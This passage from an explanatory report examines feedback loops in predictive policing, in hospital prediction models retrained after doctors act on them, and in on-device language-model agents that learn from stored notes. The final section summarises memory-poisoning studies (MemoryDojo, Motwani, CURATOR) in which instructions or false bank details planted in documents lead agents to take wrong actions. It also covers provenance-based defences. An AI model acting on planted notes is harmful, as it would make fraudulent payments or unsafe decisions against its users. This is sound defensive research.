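Semsar and colleagues note that they treated the police database as a complete record of crime, used the same reporting rate everywhere and ignored any effect of patrols on crime. They also note that they made detection depend only on the number of officers, although officers may be more alert in a place that the software has marked as risky. The detection formula probably weakens the feedback loop as well, since a second officer raises the chance of detection only from 50% to 75%, whereas doubling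 the patrols in the urn model doubles the discoveries.

Some of the drift may come from having few officers. In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing algorithms*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues argue that the choice of model can create a feedback loop even when the original data are unbiased. Semsar and colleagues reply that police in that simulation went only to the ten top-ranked areas, so hot spots would have formed even if the model had rated every area the same. A warehouse with one safety officer has the same problem, because most discoveries will come from the first few shifts the officer happens to visit.

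### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Removing all discoveries would stop the loop in the urn model but would not make the remaining records accurate. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) studied a model that trains only on victims' reports. They used a survey that asked roughly 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of crime that half-year and whether they had told the police. Across the city's 19 urban districts, the share of people who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

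The researchers simulated six years of crime to match these figures, at a fortieth of the city's population. They then deleted the unreported crimes and trained a model like PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model selected the 50 squares, each a kilometre wide, where it predicted the most crime. The last column shows how much true crime a square needed, on average, before the model selected it:

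| District | Victims of crime | Victims who reported it | True crimes per day needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |

With complete records, the figure was about 0.5 in every district that regularly had hot spots. Usaquén had the highest crime rate in the city, but the model selected about a fifth as many squares there as it should have. In Kennedy it selected 26% too many. A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so the errors came more from the data than from the choice of model.

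The simulation's prediction model was almost ideal, because its formula closely matched the one that generated the crimes. A real system would have other errors too. No simulated officers patrolled the hot spots, so the study has no feedback loop.

The urn formula can combine the two problems. If the true rates are again 10% and 20%, but residents of A report only half of the crimes there, training on reports alone would give A 20% of the patrols. Counting discoveries the same as reports would reduce its share to 14.9%, less than half of the 33.3% it should get.

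### Correcting for crimes that nobody reported

To correct for differences in crime reporting, Akpinar and colleagues divided each prediction by the district's exact reporting rate. The number of hot spots per district came out about right, but the model often picked the wrong squares within the district.

This is because dividing by the reporting rate also magnifies random variation in the number of reports. Suppose two squares in Usaquén have 10 and 5 crimes, and victims report 13% of them. On average, that gives 1.3 and 0.65 reports, but by chance the first square may have none and the second two. Dividing by 0.13 then gives estimates of 0 and about 15 crimes. The district's total is right, but its squares are ranked in the wrong order.

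Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, tried to learn the reporting rates during training. One part of their neural network estimates the true number of crimes *y* in a neighbourhood from past crime records and data on people's movements. A second part estimates the reporting rate π from census figures such as poverty and unemployment. The network trains until the product *y*π matches the number of recorded crimes. It then uses *y* alone to choose hot spots.

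The network was tested on 2020 data from Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago, using four measures of fairness and three minority groups. Compared with a similar network that ignored under-reporting, it reduced unfairness by more than 5% in 69% of the combinations of city, measure and group for property crime, and in 85% for violent crime. Accuracy mostly fell. In Minneapolis, for example, the score for property crime dropped from 0.543 to 0.444, where 1 is perfect.

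That drop is hard to interpret because Wu and Frias-Martinez could check predictions only against recorded crime. If the network correctly predicted a hot spot of unreported crime, the prediction would count as an error.

The training data also cannot show whether the network has separated *y* from π correctly. Ten recorded crimes could be half of 20 or a quarter of 40, as with the warehouse's incident rate. The separation depends on the assumption that poverty and unemployment affect only reporting, although they may also affect crime. The network also estimates *y* from past crimes, but only from those that were recorded.

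The link between poverty and crime reporting is also inconsistent. Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, had the city's lowest reporting rate. In US research that Akpinar and colleagues review, neighbourhood disadvantage was associated with less reporting of simple assaults, but not of robberies or aggravated assaults.

### How well anyone can know the reporting rates

Crime surveys provide estimates, independent of police records, of how often victims report crimes, but rarely for small areas. The US government's survey covers about 95,000 households and publishes its results for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas. In 2018, victims reported 63% of robberies to police but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults, so a single reporting rate for all crime would be wrong for most types of crime. Surveys also usually record where victims live, which may not be where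 the crime happened.

A survey fine enough to estimate the reporting rate in each square of Bogotá's grid would have to interview roughly 1.7 million people, a fifth of the city. Estimating a reporting rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points requires about 250 victims per square. If 13% of people have been victims, that means interviewing about 1,900 people in each of the nearly 900 squares.

By then the rates might have changed, partly because of the police. *Human in the Loop* (2018), a dissertation by Isaac, who co-wrote the Oakland study, describes research by Levitt on 26 large US cities, where 10% more officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. After police officers in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude, residents of minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls. Residents' reports are therefore not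 fully independent of patrols, although the urn model assumes they are.

Anyone who uses reports to judge whether a policy works faces the same problem. A reform that raises trust in the police can increase reports while crime stays the same, so *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of crime policy in Bolivia, counts true and reported crime separately. A warehouse that makes its reporting form easier to use would see a similar rise in reports, and its device could wrongly treat that rise as an increase in danger.

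*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for areas whose reporting differs from that of otherwise similar areas, but does not try to estimate how much crime goes unreported. Its results could help a city decide where to run a detailed survey. Correcting the data for unreported crime seems feasible for whole districts with a good recent survey, but not for the small squares to which the software sends patrols.

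### The vendors' reply

PredPol has said that it uses no data on arrests, drug offences or traffic citations. The makers of a rival product, HunchLab, said that they relied on victims' reports of property and violent crime. If so, the Oakland study tested the formula on data that the companies would never have used. The Markup (2021) reported that PredPol also left out data on race, which the company said "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found in other systems.

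The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), the non-profit where Lum worked, answered in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data included crime reports that had not led to an arrest, and that the researchers chose drug crime because they could compare it with a health survey. HRDAG also argues that any police records will be uneven, whether because of patrols or residents' reporting habits. The Bogotá results support that point, and leaving out race does not help if reporting differs between places.

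In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, two of whom co-founded PredPol, accept that a feedback loop may be possible with reported crime, but write that it would lead patrols towards places where residents call for help. That loop is more benign than one based on arrests, although patrols would still neglect places where victims do not call.

The researchers' own evidence comes from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Officers received a map from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random each day, and did not know which. Arrests in the marked squares were about twice as high on the algorithm's days, but so was crime, and arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly.

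The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. It cannot show whether the algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps were both biased, since both may have relied on the same records. Semsar and colleagues add that the trial did not examine how patrols concentrate after long use.

### Evidence from real patrols

Field trials have shown mixed effects on crime. In the Los Angeles trial, Brantingham and colleagues report that crime fell by 7.4% at average patrol levels with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. Akpinar and colleagues summarise two other trials. Crime did not fall significantly in Shreveport, Louisiana, while in Pittsburgh serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and by 24% in long-standing ones. Pittsburgh officers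 made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, so arrests can have added very little to any feedback loop.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on how patrols change the records. It studies a US jurisdiction with more than a million residents, where PredPol added two kinds of burglary in November 2019 to the crimes it used to predict hot spots. The software still calculated the old map, without these burglaries, but no longer sent it to police. Jabri could therefore compare squares that police were told to patrol with similar squares that the software had picked but had not shown to police.

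Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, nearly 30%, and Jabri found no sign that the crime had moved to neighboring areas. Recorded traffic incidents seem to have increased, though the evidence is weak. Calls about gunshots roughly doubled, perhaps because officers heard the shots themselves or residents were more willing to call with police nearby.

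The direction of the loop therefore depends on the type of incident. If officers mainly find offences that nobody would have reported, patrols add records, which lead the software to send more patrols. But if their presence prevents crime, there are fewer records, and the software may send officers away from the places where they were doing the most good. Jabri did not follow the software through repeated retraining and had no data on where police cars went, so the study measures one cycle of the loop and not its long-run result.

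## Hospital prediction models retrained after doctors have acted on them

Doctors who prevent harm can mislead a retrained model, just as patrols that prevent crime can. If a model warns that a patient is getting worse and doctors treat the patient in time, the record shows a warning with no harm after it, just as it would for a false alarm.

Most of these models run on hospital servers, but a bedside monitor that retrained itself would learn from the same kind of record. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) distinguishes two loops. In one, treatment succeeds, so the patient's outcome no longer reflects the danger that prompted it. In the other, a prediction changes a patient's care in a way that makes the prediction come true.

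### Correct warnings that look like false alarms

Suppose 100 patients on a ward share a pattern of readings, and 40 of them will deteriorate without extra care. The model estimates their risk at 40% and warns the doctors about all 100, because it warns whenever the risk is above 25%. The outcome depends on what share of the 40 correct warnings leads to treatment that works:

| Correct warnings that prevent the harm | Patients who deteriorate | Patients who stay well | Risk in the new records |
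|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 10% | 36 | 64 | 36% |
| 25% | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 50% | 20 | 80 | 20% |

In the last row, 20 of the 80 apparent false alarms were correct warnings. A model trained only on these records would estimate the risk at 20% and stop warning. Without warnings, 40 of the next 100 such patients would deteriorate, and a model retrained on those outcomes would start warning again.

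If *r* is the risk without extra care and *e* is the share of correct warnings that prevent the harm, the recorded risk is *r*(1 − *e*). As with unreported incidents, the records alone are not enough to work out *r* and *e* separately. But better reporting would not help here, because every entry is accurate, including those for patients who stayed well because of the extra care.

The same effect makes a good model look worse than it is. In the table, the share of warnings followed by harm falls from 40% to 20%, although the model has not changed. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* shows this by adding simulated treatments to the records of a published hospital model. The model's measured accuracy dropped significantly as treatment became more frequent and more effective, which could lead a hospital to update or abandon a model that works.

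Even a hospital's first machine learning model may have the same problem. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from King's College Hospital in London to show that existing early-warning systems can distort the evaluation of new models.

### Mistaken warnings that come true

A model might wrongly predict that a patient in intensive care will die. If the doctors trust it and switch from treatment to palliative care, the patient may die because of the prediction. The prediction then looks correct in the patient's record, and the next model is trained on that record. Similarly, a warehouse supervisor who trusts the device might report an ordinary stop as a near miss because the device had rated the shift as dangerous.

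Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this loop with about 31,000 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died. The simulation repeated four steps:

1. Use the current model to predict which patients in a new batch will die.
2. For each survivor whom the model expected to die, change the label to "died" with a probability equal to the doctors' trust in the model.
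3. Retrain the model on the altered records.
4. Reset the warning threshold to give the intended false-positive rate, the share of survivors whom the model expects to die.

With full trust, the false-positive rate on untouched test data kept rising from its initial 20%. The threshold reset did not prevent this, because it relied partly on the altered labels. Trust levels between 50% and 90% slowed the rise. Lowering doctors' trust as the model got worse helped with one type of model but not with another.

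In one of these tests, the AUC, a common measure of accuracy, stayed stable while false positives increased. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. It stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order. A validation gate that checked only the AUC would have passed every update.

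The amount of clean data mattered a lot. In a test with a fixed threshold, the false-positive rate of a model trained on 100 patients rose from 20% to 45.6% after only 30 new patients. The rate for a model trained on 1,000 patients was still 19.2% after 20 new patients. A device that starts with a few dozen incidents would be closer to the 100-patient model.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examines what strengthens the feedback loop, assuming that doctors fully trust the model. When the initial false-positive rate was 20%, large neural networks deteriorated faster than a simple linear model because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Frequent updates were no worse than rare ones if the model kept all its old data, but they did more damage if it trained only on recent data.

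In the 2020 simulation, training on the past year alone was one of the worst choices, which conflicts with the usual advice about drift. Other researchers had found that it worked best after the Boston hospital changed its record system in 2008, because the model adapted fastest. A small device with room for only recent records has to train this way unless it keeps a replay buffer of older ones.

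Both studies tried to remove the damaged records before retraining. The crudest method, dropping every new patient the model had predicted would die, worked best. According to the 2020 study, this result depends heavily on the data, because dropping those patients from its records improved the AUC even without a feedback loop. Dropping only the patients with the least certain predictions worked less well.

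The 2022 study also tested a method similar to the spam filter's RONI defence, which compares models trained with and without a given record. On loan data, the method was no better than chance at finding the labels that the loop had altered. Unlike random errors, which tend to contradict the model, these errors agree with it.

Human correction was more promising than a stricter threshold. A model with a 20% false-positive rate deteriorated less, when people corrected a random half of its mistakes, than an uncorrected model with a 10% rate. A stricter threshold removes only borderline mistakes, but random checks also catch some that the model made with high confidence.

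### The 2023 simulation of prevented harm

Adam and colleagues left out the harm that correct warnings prevent and deliberately assumed full trust as a worst case. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues called the earlier assumptions unrealistic and ran simulations that included prevented harm, using data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. The final version of the paper appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023.

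They set each model to catch 90% of the patients who had the outcome and measured its specificity, the share of the other patients about whom it correctly gave no warning. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the published losses in three scenarios:

- A hospital retrains a model that predicts death in intensive care. It lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.
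- A hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then trains a new model to predict death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, because preventing kidney injuries had also prevented some deaths.
- A hospital uses both models at once. Acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition and can make the other prediction out of date. Each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

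These are relative losses. In the preprint, for example, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining, a 39% loss, even though only 5% of correct warnings had prevented a death.

The drop in specificity seems large for so few changed labels, and another assumption may explain much of it. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that doctors would neglect some patients whom the model classed as safe, so that 1% of those who should have survived died. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 0.60 if the model had no effect on care, 0.48 if 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, and 0.41 if 50% did. It fell by 12 percentage points between the first two scenarios, but by only another 7 when ten times as many warnings prevented a death. The deaths from neglect probably also first appear in the 5% scenario. These deaths are hard to predict, and a model that must catch 90% of all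 deaths has to flag many more patients to include them.

The remedies helped only partly. Adding data on which patients had already received care because of a warning made the model rely too much on that data, and it did worse on later patients. Dropping those patients from the training data mostly restored one measure of accuracy but not specificity.

### What happened with a model in real use

Since these simulations, researchers in Toronto have measured how often doctors act on a real model's warnings. The model, CHARTwatch, has predicted deterioration on medical wards at St. Michael's Hospital since October 2020. To learn whether retraining it would be safe, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. They reported the study in a research poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*.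 Adam and a colleague, Goldenberg, had also worked on the simulations from 2020 and 2022.

Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Agreement was associated with their next actions, such as ordering tests or starting treatment. The earlier simulations assumed full trust, but these clinicians rejected a third of the alerts. Because they had already expected many of the others, the model probably changed fewer outcomes than its accuracy would suggest.

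Colacci and colleagues then simulated repeated retraining with settings based on these observations. In the setting closest to CHARTwatch's real performance, alerts prevented the harm in 10% of cases. Each retraining reduced the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. In the 2022 preprint by Vaid and colleagues, a single retraining reduced the AUC by 9.5% when alerts prevented only 5% of deaths.

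The Toronto result deserves more weight because its assumptions come from a working ward. But the study was small and limited to one hospital, and judging from a chart whether an alert prevented harm involves some guesswork. The retraining was also simulated, so nobody has yet measured how a retrained CHARTwatch affects patients' care.

Colacci and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to remove from the retraining data every patient who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since treatment might have changed the outcome. They conclude that this may help.

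But removing only these patients can distort the data in the other direction. Suppose the hospital also has records of 100 similar patients from before the model was in use, 40 of whom deteriorated. It adds the 100 new patients from the first table and retrains on both groups. The true risk without extra care is still 40%, but the model learns these figures:

| Correct warnings that prevent the harm | Keep all records | Drop alerted patients who stayed well | Drop all alerted patients |
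|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 56% | 40% |
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 40% |

At CHARTwatch's rate of about 10%, keeping all the records gives an error of 2 percentage points, while dropping the patients who stayed well gives an error of 16. Most of the warnings about those patients were ordinary false alarms, and the model has to be trained on them to learn when not to warn. The AUC might not reveal the problem, because overestimating the risk of patients already ranked near the top barely changes the order.

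Dropping all alerted patients gives the right answer here, which may be why this crude method did best in the earlier simulations. But the model's information about its highest-risk patients then comes only from the old records, so retraining effectively doesn't update the model for them.

### What it costs to leave a model frozen

A frozen model avoids both loops but gets worse as patients and hospitals change. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) reconstructed commercial models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and tested them on data from different years. Only some of the models deteriorated. In the most notable case, the AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, barely better than guessing.

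Some of this drift is clinical and some is technical. A new record system can store the same blood pressure under a different code, so a model no longer receives it. Adam and colleagues avoided a sharp drop in performance in 2008 by matching the old codes to the new ones. Even so, their frozen model's AUC tended to be lower in years with more women relative to men and in years with more patients in their forties. These are only correlations over about 20 years, but they suggest that the mix of patients affects performance.

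Patients' risk can also change quickly. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* tested alerts about the drugs given to hospital patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 26.8% of the control group had one of the bad outcomes the trial counted, compared with 16.8% of similar patients before the pandemic. A model last updated before the pandemic would probably have underestimated the control group's risk.

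In the 2020 simulation by Adam and colleagues, a frozen model did much worse than one updated with correct labels, but better than one updated with labels altered by the feedback loop. Whether to update a model therefore depends on how strongly it affects the records used to retrain it. The Toronto figures suggest that this effect can be small enough for careful updating to be worthwhile, at least for a while.

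### Updates that change the answer for individual patients

Updating a model can improve its average accuracy and still reverse its prediction for a particular patient. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (April 2026) measured this in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, using four datasets with about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people with type 1 diabetes, all under 20. Each wore a glucose sensor, so the labels came from measurements rather than staff reports.

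The model predicted whether a patient would have more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar in a week. The researchers divided each dataset into six periods and compared four ways of updating the model. None of the predictions reached a patient or doctor during the study, so neither feedback loop could affect the results.

Without updates, the average AUC was 0.59 to 0.62. Training on only the latest period gave 0.60 to 0.61, and training on all past data gave 0.64 to 0.65. Training on a random sample of past data, about as large as one period, worked almost as well as using the full history, which is encouraging for devices with little memory. These scores are all low, so the model would be of limited use to a clinic.

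Between one update and the next, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped from high risk to low risk or back. Bilionis and colleagues called a patient's predictions unstable if more than 20% of them flipped over the whole series of updates. The share of such patients varied between groups:

| Comparison | Group with more unstable predictions | Group with fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Older, 4.2% | Younger, 1.3% |
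| Sex | Female, 5.2% | Male, 4.2% |
| Household income | Lower, 5.4% | Higher, 3.6% |
| Caregiver's education | Lower, 5.1% | Higher, 4.4% |

Most of these differences are small. If half the participants were female, the gap between the sexes would be two or three children. The age gap is the largest and would be worth checking in a bigger group.

Bilionis and colleagues also report that training on the latest period alone consistently increased inequality between groups, but their results are more mixed. In the share of high-risk weeks that the model caught, this method had larger gaps by age, education and income than training on all past data. But its gap by sex was 0.13, the smallest of the four methods, compared with 0.21 for the model that was never updated.

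The researchers then let the model withhold a prediction when a patient looked unlike anyone in the training data. This generally improved accuracy on the remaining cases, but the model often withheld predictions for 8.4% of patients from lower-income households, compared with 5.3% of those from higher-income households. Such a safeguard can leave some groups with less help from the model.

An update that adds a new kind of data can have larger effects. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) added laboratory results to a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission to hospital. The model ranked patients three hours after arrival, when some had no results yet. The top 20% of its ranking included only 4.2% of the patients who had no results and later needed admission, compared with 18.8% when the model was retrained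 in the ordinary way, without laboratory data. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

The updated model caught more patients overall, so it would have done better on a test of average performance. But patients without results dropped down the list because many of those with results now scored higher. Reserving a share of the alerts for patients without results reversed most or all of the loss, with almost no downside. The warehouse could have the same problem if it gave wearable sensors only to the day crew, since the night shifts might then drop down the device's list even though their risk hadn't changed.

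### Three remedies and who pays for them

Vaid and colleagues recommend logging who saw each prediction and whether they acted on it. A hospital could then identify the outcomes that a warning may have changed, instead of treating every alerted patient's outcome as suspect. The burden falls mainly on staff, who have more to record and may worry that managers or lawyers will use the log against them. Vaid and colleagues add that hospitals without such a log would have to stop using their models until they had one, depriving patients of useful warnings.

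A log records that a doctor treated a patient after an alert, but not whether the patient would have deteriorated without treatment. Comparing treated and untreated patients does not settle this, because doctors tend to ignore alerts about patients who look well. Adam and colleagues suggest recording a doctor's opinion just before and just after the prediction appears, for a random sample of patients. This would show how much the model influenced the doctor, but it would cause a short delay.

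Hospitals can withhold alerts from a random sample of patients, whose outcomes then directly show the risk without the model's influence. The kidney trial did this to find out whether its alerts worked. Doctors could have learned from the alerts and treated the other patients differently too. The investigators found no significant sign of this, though such a test can miss a small effect.

Withholding alerts raises an ethical problem because some patients may come to harm that an alert would have prevented. To estimate a risk of 40% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital would have to withhold alerts from about 370 high-risk patients. If alerts prevent half of the harm, about 74 of these patients would deteriorate unnecessarily. If alerts prevent 10%, about 15 would. The better the model works, the more distorted its records are, but the harder it is to justify withholding its alerts. A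 trial is therefore easiest to defend before anyone knows whether the alerts help.

Adam and colleagues doubt that clinics would accept random decisions, since doctors may lose trust in a model that treats two similar patients differently. Comparing wards with and without alerts avoids the need for random decisions. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the clinical evaluation of CHARTwatch covered 13,649 admissions to general medicine and 8,470 to specialist wards without alerts. Records from wards without alerts are free of the model's influence, and hospitals can collect them without switching any alerts off. But patients on specialist wards have different illnesses, so a model trained on their records may be less accurate elsewhere.

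A hospital can drop the affected records without withholding alerts from any patient or doing new research. But this puts future patients who resemble the ones removed at a disadvantage. They are at the highest risk, and the model learns least about how their illnesses and treatments are changing. If the model warns about one group more often than others, that group also loses the most records. Without a log of which alerts changed care, the hospital has to drop every alerted patient, including the many whose care the alert did not change.

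A single bedside monitor could drop records by itself, but it would see too few patients to run a practical trial on its own. If it flagged 100 high-risk patients a year and withheld one alert in ten, it would need about 37 years to collect 370 outcomes unaffected by its alerts. A hospital would have to pool results from dozens of monitors, which means sending patient data off the device.

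## Language-model agents that learn by storing experience on the device

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model plans the steps of a task and carries them out with tools, such as an email account or a robot arm. The agent can learn without changing the model's weights, the internal numbers that the models in the earlier cases change when they learn. Instead, it saves notes about past tasks and incidents and reads them again later.

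Some of these agents run on edge devices. Apple, Google and other companies now ship language models that run on phones (Wu, Ding and colleagues, *Forget to Improve*, 2026), and robots run similar agents. Saving short text notes suits these devices because it takes far less memory and power than retraining a language model.

### From an incident to a note and back

Suppose the warehouse computer runs such an agent, and a forklift skids on the ramp at bay 3. The agent could learn from this as follows:

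1. The model condenses the incident report and the sensor readings into a short note: "Ramp at bay 3 stays slippery for an hour after rain."
2. Software scores the note for usefulness and, in some systems, for trustworthiness.
3. Before each later task, the software looks for notes close in meaning to the task and copies them into the model's input.
4. When the memory is full, the software deletes the notes with the lowest scores.

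An agent that learns by storing notes avoids catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense, because new notes cannot overwrite the skills stored in its weights. However, it still loses any notes the software deletes.

### How a false note differs from a poisoned weight

If an agent stores a false note as text, a supervisor can read and delete it, and the agent will make its next decision without it. A false entry used to train a neural network is harder to remove because it changes many weights slightly, and nobody can easily tell which ones.

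But a false note can change the agent's behaviour on the next task for which the software retrieves it, whereas a false training record has no effect until the next round of training and may barely change the model even then.

An agent that acts on a false note may also copy the falsehood into a new note about what it did. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured this with five memory systems in *MemoryDojo*. Their agent worked through sequences of office tasks, such as handling email and bank payments. They added one malicious instruction to something the agent read during the first task, then watched how it handled the later tasks.

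A simple instruction from the attacker made the agent do what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. Instructions refined by trial and error for each system raised the range to 9%–46%. In the refined attacks, 37% to 63% of the retrievals that brought back malicious content included a copy or a rewritten note. Deleting only the original would have left these in place.

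The attack was weaker when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. On a mixture of tasks, the agent then did what the attacker wanted at most 5.3% of the time. A newly installed device is probably the most vulnerable, because it has few other notes to compete with a false one.

Removing false notes from an agent's memory depends on knowing where each note came from. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) simulated an office assistant over 60 sessions and then tried to remove everything it had learned from malicious documents. Between 67% and 93% of the saved false items stayed in memory when the notes did not record their sources, and none stayed when they did. Motwani did not measure how many legitimate notes the clean-up also removed.

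### A score that counts where a note came from

Wu and colleagues built a system called CURATOR for small computers that have to limit their memory. It gives each note *m* a score per byte:

ρ(*m*) = (*V*(*m*) − λ*H*(*m*)) / *b*(*m*).

Here *b* is the note's size, *V* its estimated value and *H* its estimated harm. The weight on harm, λ, is normally 1. The software fills the memory with the highest-scoring notes and tries to shorten a note before dropping it.

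The value is the product of three numbers: how likely recent kinds of task are to retrieve the note, how much it helps the agent's answers, and how much shorter it is than the full record of the episode. The harm is the sum of two:

*H*(*m*) = η(*m*) + π(*m*).

The term η is high for a very specific note about a task unlike the current ones. The term π, between 0 and 1, is the risk from the note's origin. It depends on whether the note came from outside, another device or the agent itself, how often the note has reinforced itself across sessions, and how much it reads like an instruction. Wu and colleagues fixed the weights in π beforehand, so an attacker cannot shift them by feeding data to the device.

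For example, suppose a genuine note and a poisoned one each take up 250 bytes and have η = 0.05. The genuine note has a value of 0.6 and an origin risk π of 0.05. The poisoned one has a value of 0.9, because the attacker wrote it to look useful, and an origin risk of 0.95. The genuine note scores 0.002 and the poisoned one −0.0004. Without π, the scores would be 0.0022 and 0.0034, and the software would rank the poisoned note higher.

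The score has two likely weaknesses in a safety device. CURATOR has no correct answers to check against, so it estimates a note's helpfulness by whether the model's repeated answers agree. A false note that makes the agent consistently wrong could therefore score well. The score also favours notes that resemble recent tasks, so CURATOR might discard a warning about an icy ramp during the summer.

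### Two to fifteen poisoned notes

Wu and colleagues tested CURATOR on simulated household and tool-use tasks in which later episodes conflicted with earlier ones. The main model had 3 billion weights. They added four poisoned notes per run and measured how often the attack worked on a set of the attacker's queries. "Vulnerable tasks" in this table are those that outdated or overly specific notes could spoil:

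| How the memory chooses notes | Size | Accuracy, all tasks | Accuracy, vulnerable tasks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 287 KB | 52.8% | 29.4% | 75% |
| Keeps the most recent | 107 KB | 55.6% | 32.9% | 75% |
| CURATOR without the origin term | 108 KB | 60.4% | 41.7% | 75% |
| CURATOR | 107 KB | 60.5% | 42.0% | 0% |

Deleting notes alone did not stop the attack, and the origin term made almost no difference to accuracy. The best competing method reached 58.6% on all tasks, and its difference from the method tested here is within the random variation between runs, so the evidence for better security is much stronger than for better accuracy.

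The success rate stayed at 0% with the origin term and close to 80% without it as the number of poisoned notes varied from two to fifteen. Wu and colleagues explain that the poison could enter the memory only through CURATOR's check, and every poisoned note scored too low to pass.

An attacker who could forge a note's origin, so that it seemed to come from the agent's own experience, did better, reaching a 30% success rate with fifteen poisoned notes. That is still well below the 75% reached with four notes against an unprotected memory, probably because the check also looks for instruction-like wording. An attacker who forged the origin and also wrote the notes as plain statements might succeed more often.

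Wu and colleagues also ran the system on two robot arms, each controlled by a Jetson AGX Orin computer, with a more powerful Jetson AGX Thor as a hub. Compared with keeping every note, CURATOR reduced the energy per decision from 12.8 to 8.2 joules on the Orin and from 27.0 to 16.1 joules on the Thor, without slowing decisions down. When the devices shared every note over their wireless link, poisoned notes succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 2% when CURATOR limited sharing to high-scoring notes.

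These are powerful machines for edge devices. The Orin has 64 gigabytes of memory, and the language model alone takes up about 1.5 gigabytes, so the hardware did not require the researchers' 107-kilobyte limit. On such a machine, the energy saving of 36% to 40% is a better reason to delete notes than the space saved.

### Showing the origin or enforcing it

Software can also keep each note in memory and label it with its origin. Motwani compared labels that the model could see but ignore with labels that the surrounding software enforced. In the enforced version, a note from outside could not trigger an action, such as a payment, until the user confirmed it. Motwani tested each of six models on 150 false items planted in documents, such as a changed bank account for a supplier.

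| Model | No labels | Labels visible | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The figures are the shares of planted items that later caused a wrong action. The remaining 5% for Llama came from cases where the simulated user approved a false item. Llama was also the only model tested that anyone can download, and a device that has to work offline needs a downloaded model. One model is weak evidence, but it suggests that a device should enforce the labels rather than rely on the model to follow them.

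Even when there was no attack, enforcement lowered the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user to 86% for every model, because the user had to confirm or supply each outside fact once. During a night shift, there may be nobody available to do this.

The software also needs a rule for how far to trust a summary that combines several notes. If a summary of a trusted and an untrusted note counts as untrusted, the software no longer treats the user's own statement as trusted. In Motwani's test, this made some models repeatedly ask for details the user had already given. Judging trust from a note's wording instead doesn't solve the problem, because false notes that sound confident are then rated as highly trustworthy, according to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026).

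### Why an origin check misses honest mistakes

Suppose the supervisor has the ramp at bay 2 resurfaced but types "bay 3" into the tablet. The note comes from a trusted person through the proper channel and does not read like an instruction, so an origin check would not reject it. On the next wet night, the agent lets forklifts take the ramp at bay 3, which is still slippery, at full speed.

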